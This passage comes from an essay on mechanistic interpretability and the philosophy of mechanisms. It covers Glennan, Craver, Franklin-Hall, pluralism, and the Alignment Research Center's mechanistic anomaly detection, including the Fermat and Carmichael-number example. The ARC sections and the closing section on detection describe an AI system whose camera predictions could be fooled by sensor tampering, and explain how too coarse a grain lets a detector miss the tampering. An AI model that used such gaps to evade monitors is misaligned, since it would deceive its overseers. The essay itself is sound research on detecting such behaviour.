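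Another check is to vary the grain. If a group of samples stays together with 200, 400 and 800 clusters, it probably does not depend on the choice of 400. This is informative for methods that cluster afresh for each number, but not for a tree like the one Franco and colleagues used, where every finer grouping subdivides a coarser one by construction. With a tree, a researcher can vary the units instead. A division that appears with nodes, with edges, and with edges plus singular vectors is more secure than one that appears only with the last of these, the finest grain. A division found only at that grain may still be real, though, because GPT-2 small can send different signals through the same head. For methods that split a network's weights into parts, a researcher should vary both the capacity and the coefficients of the terms in the objective.

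A stable grouping can pass both checks without reflecting separate mechanisms, so the groups also need a transfer test. In Pythia, one could run the circuit for "working at" on the "commuting to" prompts with every edge outside the circuit ablated. If it still found the right name, the two families would be variants of one mechanism, at least by this test. If it failed, restoring only the extra computation on the second "to" would show whether that accounted for the whole difference. In GPT-2 small, removing the "second item" signal should damage the answers when the right name comes second and leave them intact when it comes first. If it damaged both equally, dividing the prompts into two families would have exaggerated a difference that the model does not depend on.

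## Whether a purpose must settle what counts as one mechanism

A researcher who tests whether a model depends on some difference must specify what the model depends on it for. In the proposed test on Pythia, this was finding the right name. Many philosophers of science think that where a mechanism begins and ends always depends on a phenomenon in the same way, because every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon. If they are right, a task-agnostic method must either bring in a phenomenon in some other way or leave the boundaries undecided.

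### Mechanisms as mechanisms for something

In 1996, the philosopher Stuart Glennan argued that we cannot identify a mechanism without saying what it does. The idea is at least 25 years older, but philosophers now sometimes call it Glennan's Law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. The reasoning behind it can be set out in four steps:

1. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities are responsible for something.
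2. Any real system also contains parts that contribute nothing to that outcome. Being inside the system is therefore not enough to make something part of the mechanism. It also has to be relevant.
3. Relevance depends on the phenomenon. An engine's intake valve belongs to the mechanism that drives the engine and to the one that makes its noise, but some parts matter to only one of the two.
4. Until somebody specifies a phenomenon, therefore, no fact determines which parts a mechanism includes.

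The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test of relevance he called *mutual manipulability*. A part belongs to a mechanism if it lies inside the system, if intervening on the part changes the phenomenon, and if intervening on the phenomenon changes what the part does. An attention head would pass if ablating it made GPT-2 small worse at finding "Mary" and setting the model to find a name changed the head's activity. Describing either experiment requires naming the task.

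The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several problems with the test. Some parts that seem relevant fail it. Intervening on the whole behaviour changes many parts at once, much as a new prompt changes the activations of every attention head. The test also requires the part to lie inside the system, which presupposes a boundary. Many philosophers now regard mutual manipulability as evidence of relevance and not as a definition of it. In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Povich defined a relevant part as one that lies causally between the input and the output of the phenomenon, so their definition also requires a phenomenon to be specified.

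Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, applied this kind of reasoning to the popular view that a scientific category is natural if some mechanism keeps its typical properties together. He objected that convention is "partly but ineliminably" involved in deciding which mechanisms define categories, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one particular mechanism ends and another begins. If so, mechanisms cannot provide a neutral way to settle disputes about categories, because the same disputes arise about the mechanisms.

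Deciding where a mechanism ends is the boundary question. Deciding what counts as one type of mechanism resembles the grouping question, but types have to be distinguished from particular mechanisms. Two predictions that depend on the same weights use one particular mechanism twice. If two separate sets of heads each carried out the same copying algorithm, the network would contain two particular mechanisms of one type. Some disagreements between the standards may therefore arise because they are used to count different things, since shared parameters are evidence about particular mechanisms and a shared algorithm is evidence about types.

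Neuroscientists also have to decide when to split a category. They divide memory into declarative memory (for facts and events) and procedural memory (for skills) because brain damage can impair one without the other. The best-known case is H.M., who had his hippocampus removed on both sides to relieve severe epilepsy. In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004), Craver argued that whether such evidence justifies splitting a category depends on how the parts realise the capacity. Likewise, showing that an ablation harms one skill and spares another may not be enough to establish that a network has two mechanisms.

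### A phenomenon does not determine the parts

The four steps concern which parts are relevant, so they can be applied only once the system has been divided into parts. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, showed that this division can be made badly. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters when its receiving end is exposed to them. The textbook explanation describes receptors, channels and ions. Someone could instead cut the neuron into four large chunks and say that exposure changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the next, and so on until the last one releases neurotransmitters. This account is true, describes causes and gets from the input to the output, but it is a bad explanation.

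Philosophers have proposed several requirements for good parts, and Franklin-Hall argued that quarter-neurons meet them. We can detect their properties with different instruments and manipulate one to affect something else, and they exist in healthy cells. The most promising requirement is that a part have stable properties, but it is hard to say how stable. Quarter-neurons qualify if some stable properties are enough. Requiring parts to be as stable as possible would leave only the particles of basic physics, since even proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall also considered requiring only that the properties that produce the behaviour be stable wherever the behaviour is, but quarter-neurons generally pass that test too.

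Dividing GPT-2 small's 12 layers into four blocks of three is like dividing a neuron into quarters. We could explain indirect object identification by saying that each block changes the residual stream and passes it to the next. Although the behaviour is fixed and every statement in this explanation is true, we would learn almost nothing from it about how the model finds the name.

Franklin-Hall thought it very clear that scientists routinely choose good parts, but she complained that philosophers had not said what makes those parts good. In interpretability, starting from a behaviour helps researchers decide what to include in a mechanism, but it gives them no general way to divide it into parts. Task-agnostic methods are therefore at no disadvantage in making that division.

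### Whether training supplies the phenomenon

Task-agnostic methods do bring in a phenomenon, and they can do so through the loss, the choice of data and the similarity measure. The gradient clusters and the susceptibility clusters both depend on the next-token loss, so their phenomenon is the prediction of text. The choice of data makes the phenomenon more specific. When Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences about athletes, a part counted as needed only if the model needed it for at least one of those sentences. The similarity measure determines which differences matter. Gordon and colleagues got different clusters after they stopped favouring weight changes that kept the loss low.

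So these methods comply with Glennan's Law, but their phenomenon, predicting text, is so broad that it does little to pick out individual mechanisms. Almost every part of a language model that does anything is relevant to predicting text. Relevance can therefore separate the parts in use from the idle ones, but it cannot determine which of the parts in use belong together.

Someone might still hope that training provides narrower phenomena without a researcher's help. The philosopher Justin Garson requires that a mechanism for a phenomenon have been selected, in some sense, for producing it. Evolution selects hearts for pumping blood, not for making noise. Training similarly keeps weight changes that lower the loss, so we could say that a group of weights is a mechanism for whatever it did that lowered the loss.

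This proposal is attractive because it makes the phenomenon a matter of the network's history. However, training adjusts every weight according to its effect on the average loss over a batch of text, without sorting those effects into skills, so a researcher still has to decide whether some weights helped with "names after *gave*" or with "names". The proposal would also rule out some mechanisms that people want to find. If a model has a harmful behaviour that training never rewarded, its weights were not selected for producing that behaviour, but a safety researcher would still want to know which parts are responsible.

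### Boundaries that nobody chose

A realist about mechanisms can accept that researchers choose what to study and still hold that the divisions between parts exist independently of that choice. The main argument comes from Herbert Simon, who observed that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. He imagined two watchmakers who are often interrupted. One builds small units and then joins them, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on. The other builds each watch as a single whole and has to start again after every interruption. Simon expected evolved systems to resemble the first watchmaker's watches, because damage to one unit does not destroy the rest.

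Algorithms can find nearly independent units in a map of causes and effects without information about the system's purpose. Researchers can draw other boundaries, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they will probably struggle to find simple generalisations if they do. A boundary that cuts through many interactions leaves more connections to describe than one between nearly independent units. By this standard, four blocks of layers are a poor division if the important interactions run between particular heads in different blocks.

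Whether trained networks are nearly decomposable is an empirical question. Simon's reason for expecting near-decomposability applies to them only loosely, because training does not obviously reward a network for surviving the loss of a part. Some evidence also suggests that they are not nearly decomposable. In the parity networks, for example, unrelated tasks shared neurons.

The original version of the encyclopedia's entry, *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), reports a different objection that Craver made in 2007. He argued that we can't tell from an interaction's strength whether it matters to what we are explaining, so we must decide what the mechanism does before we can decide what counts as part of it. A possible example is the subcomponent in the 67-million-parameter model that probably just sets the general size of the activations. An algorithm that used only interaction strength could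 link it to almost everything downstream, but most explanations would treat it as a background condition.

A realist could appeal to the network's shortest description instead, but its length depends on how many bits are used to name a part, as the merging rule for subcomponents shows. In both cases the network determines the answer only after someone has chosen a measure. The realist can fairly reply that choosing a measure is much less than choosing the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues chose their objective, for example, but not the result that attention to recent tokens is spread across several heads.

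### Several correct divisions

Most philosophers who write about mechanisms hold a mixture of these views, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls perspectival realism. Our interests determine which phenomena we investigate and in how much detail, and the causal structure of the world determines which descriptions are true. These philosophers differ mainly over how much our interests and the world's causal structure each contribute. In 2002, Glennan described mechanisms as stable arrangements of parts, which suggests a world that is fairly neatly divided. By 2017, he and Phyllis Illari were arguing that there are several equally objective ways to sort mechanisms into kinds. William Bechtel puts more weight on scientists' interests and cognitive limits. In 2022, Craver and two colleagues defended the pluralist view that no single level of abstraction is uniquely correct for judging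 whether two mechanisms are the same.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) applied pluralism to neural networks. They criticised the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", which they found in other researchers' talk of true features and of carving networks at their joints. They argued that feature splitting looks like a failure only if one expects a single correct set of features. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context.

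Their main analogy is with levels in biology. A neuron's firing is a simple activity to someone who studies a brain circuit, and a mechanism made of ion channels to someone who studies the cell. Neither level is more real. This is a good argument against insisting on the smallest parts, but it supports only a mild pluralism. The ion channels are inside the neuron, so the two descriptions are compatible. Interpretability researchers often face divisions that cut across each other. For example, a set of features for every combination of colour and shape is not a more detailed version of a set with separate features for colour and for shape. If the two sets predict different effects for the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong about the network.

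A pluralist can still reject many divisions outright. In the two-weight model, the parts (1, 7), (7, 1) and (−7, −7) add up to the right weights, but the claim that sample A needs only the first is false for any purpose. By contrast, addition samples can legitimately be sorted either by digit position or by whether they receive a carry, because both sortings are accurate and each helps answer a different question.

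Hu and colleagues take a more empirical position and want researchers to treat the choice of unit (a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across many neurons) as a hypothesis. The phenomenon constrains this choice, so researchers need to describe the phenomenon precisely enough to know what sort of organisation an explanation has to capture. They can then test the choice against evidence from neighbouring levels. If they find a neuron that responds selectively to some property, for instance, they can check whether the rest of the population can perform the computation without it. The right unit can change as the evidence comes in. Philosophers have also observed this in the history of biology, where descriptions of a phenomenon and of its mechanism tend to develop together.

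One of their examples from neuroscience shows how the number of mechanisms can depend on the question. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, a region in each half of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Hu and colleagues describe the two sides as partly redundant modules, each able to restore the other. Someone who wants to explain the recovery needs two mechanisms and a connection between them, but someone who agrees about every experiment and wants to explain how a plan lasts through an undisturbed waiting period could reasonably treat the whole arrangement as one mechanism.

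### Sameness as having the same explanation

A proposal from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, makes the dependence on a phenomenon explicit. ARC usually illustrates it with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people check on the diamond through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show after each plan it might carry out. Normally, it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. But it would make the same prediction for a plan that puts a screen with a picture of a diamond in front of the camera and lets a thief take the real one.

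ARC wants to detect the difference without first having to define tampering. Its approach, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, starts with an explanation of why the system predicts a visible diamond in normal cases. If that explanation also accounts for the same prediction under a new plan, the two predictions have the same mechanism. Otherwise the mechanism is different, and the plan should raise an alarm.

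This criterion requires an output to explain, but no list of parts and no particular choice between heads and weights. It leaves open how general the explanation should be. "The camera works and the diamond is in the vault" covers only the normal cases, while "Something that looks like a diamond is in front of the lens" also covers the screen. Under the broader explanation, theft and safekeeping would count as one mechanism. ARC had no formal definition of distinct mechanisms in 2022 and described finding one as part of its research.

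### Two reasons for passing a primality test

The best example of a hard case in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) comes from number theory. The Fermat test quickly checks whether a number *n* is prime by picking a random smaller number *a* and computing the remainder when aⁿ is divided by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. Primes always pass. Most other numbers fail for some choice of *a*, and repeating the test soon rules them out, but a few, called *Carmichael numbers*, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561.

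This follows from Fermat's theorem that if *p* is a prime that does not divide *a*, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. If *p* is a factor of *n* and p − 1 divides n − 1, then a^(n−1) also leaves a remainder of 1, so aⁿ and *a* have the same remainder when divided by *p*. (If *p* does divide *a*, both remainders are 0.) When p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor *p* of *n*, and no prime factor occurs twice, aⁿ − a is divisible by all the factors and therefore by *n*, so *n* passes.

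| n | Prime factors | Does every p − 1 divide n − 1? | Remainder of 2ⁿ divided by n | Result for a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | Yes | 2 | Pass |
| 15 | 3, 5 | No (4 does not divide 14) | 8 | Fail |
| 9 | 3, 3 | Yes, but 3 occurs twice | 8 | Fail |
| 561 | 3, 11, 17 | Yes (2, 10 and 16 divide 560) | 2 | Pass |

ARC mentions only the condition that p − 1 divides n − 1, but the case n = 9 shows that the condition about repeated factors is also needed.

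A prime meets the conditions trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 meets them by what ARC calls a bunch of favourable coincidences, so ARC treats these as two mechanisms for the same result. But the general condition on the factors explains why both numbers pass the test, so by the criterion of shared explanation they could also count as one. Someone who wants primes has a reason to separate them, while someone who only wants to predict the test's result does not. ARC worries about a person who uses the test to search for a large prime with some additional property. If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number.

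The example also shows that ARC's idea of a mechanism differs from the standards of shared computation and shared parameters. A program that runs the Fermat test uses the same parts to perform the same kind of repeated multiplication on 13 and on 561, so a circuit found on primes would transfer perfectly to Carmichael numbers. But the calculation comes out as it does for different reasons in the two cases, and those reasons depend on facts about the number that the program never computes. Comparing edges, weights or gradients might therefore reveal nothing unusual.

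### A discriminator and a way of finding one

The Rabin–Miller test can detect Carmichael numbers quickly, even enormous ones. If *n* is an odd prime and a^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, we can keep halving the exponent, and the first remainder other than 1 must be n − 1. For 561 and *a* = 2, the exponents 560 and 280 both give 1, but 140 gives 67, so 561 is not prime. The test catches any composite number with high probability after a few random choices of *a*. There is therefore an efficient *discriminator*, a procedure that tells the two mechanisms apart on a given input.

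The remaining problem is how to find it. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they first had a fast and reliable way to exclude Carmichael numbers. ARC imagines that training produces a network that has learned something like the Fermat test. An automatic method would have to derive the better test from this network without relying on any facts about numbers, which ARC calls "a tall order". The stronger tests are also somewhat more complicated than the original, so they might be much harder to learn.

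ARC suggests one way a general method could succeed. If the better test could be specified by pointing to parts of the original (for example, "randomise these steps"), using fewer additional parameters than the original test needed, finding the discriminator might be no harder than learning the original. ARC had not found such a specification for either of the two stronger tests it considered. It thought one was plausible, especially for the test that is a randomised version of a method called AKS.

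It would be worse if two mechanisms were distinct but no efficient discriminator existed. Slow methods might still tell them apart, just as trial division would eventually factor a Carmichael number, so the difference would be real. But no practical interpretability method could detect it, and training a model to report it would also fail, because training cannot produce an efficient procedure that does not exist.

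In 2022, ARC knew of no clear example of sufficiently distinct mechanisms that can't be told apart efficiently. It hoped to show that they always can be, and gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. One reason for doubt is that a claim about all possible computations would have consequences throughout mathematics, and such claims are usually false. Another is that a calculation can depend on hidden structure without making it explicit. For example, computing a determinant can show that a pairing of a network's points exists without identifying any of the pairs. The lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence while "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition, because a defender of the claim can always say that the mechanisms in a proposed counterexample weren't distinct.

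These are worst-case arguments, and ARC acknowledges that a contrived example might interest only theorists. They still undermine the easy answer that two mechanisms are the same if our best methods cannot separate them. Before the 1970s, no known fast test separated primes from Carmichael numbers, so by that answer anyone who needed a fast test would have had to count them as a single case.

### Which purposes need which grain

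Williams and colleagues suggest that different decompositions may suit controlling a model's outputs, understanding how it generalises, and detecting deception, but they do not work out how fine-grained a decomposition each purpose needs. The experiments on circuits and weights support some rough answers for three practical purposes.

Someone who edits a model needs units that can be changed without disturbing anything else. Whole heads are often too coarse. Yang and colleagues found that one head can do different work in different tasks, and removing such a head could damage performance on all of them. A single subcomponent can be too fine if other parts produce the same behaviour, or take over when it is removed, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. The right unit also depends on the edit. Christensen and Smith suppressed only the step from Tiger Woods to his sport, so for their edit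 the model's information about Tiger Woods was at least two units, though it would be one for an edit meant to remove every trace of him.

Detecting an unusual cause requires only separating normal from abnormal causes of one kind of output. A fine grain can produce false alarms. At the grain that Franco and colleagues used, a detector that had seen Pythia process only "working at" might flag "commuting to". If the grain is too coarse, the account of normal behaviour also covers the abnormal case. This could happen by accident, as the mixed circuits of Rai and colleagues illustrate. If some of the supposedly normal samples involve tampering, a circuit averaged over all of them may include the machinery for both normal and tampered cases and look faithful on every sample. A detector therefore needs to ignore many real differences between computations while still catching the one its users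 care about, which only they can specify.

Forecasting which skills a larger model will acquire requires units that exist in models of different sizes. Individual heads and weights are unsuitable, because head 9 in layer 9 of one model has no particular counterpart in another. Hu and colleagues note that algorithms are more constant across model sizes than components are, which favours a coarse description of the network. But the samples may need to be divided finely, since the quantization hypothesis predicts that larger models mostly add rarer skills, and a broad group of samples would hide them. Groups whose losses fall together as models grow would be useful for forecasting even if the samples in a group used different weights. If two skills always appeared at the same model size, a forecaster could treat them as one without changing the forecast, but someone editing the model to remove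 only one of them would still have to tell them apart.
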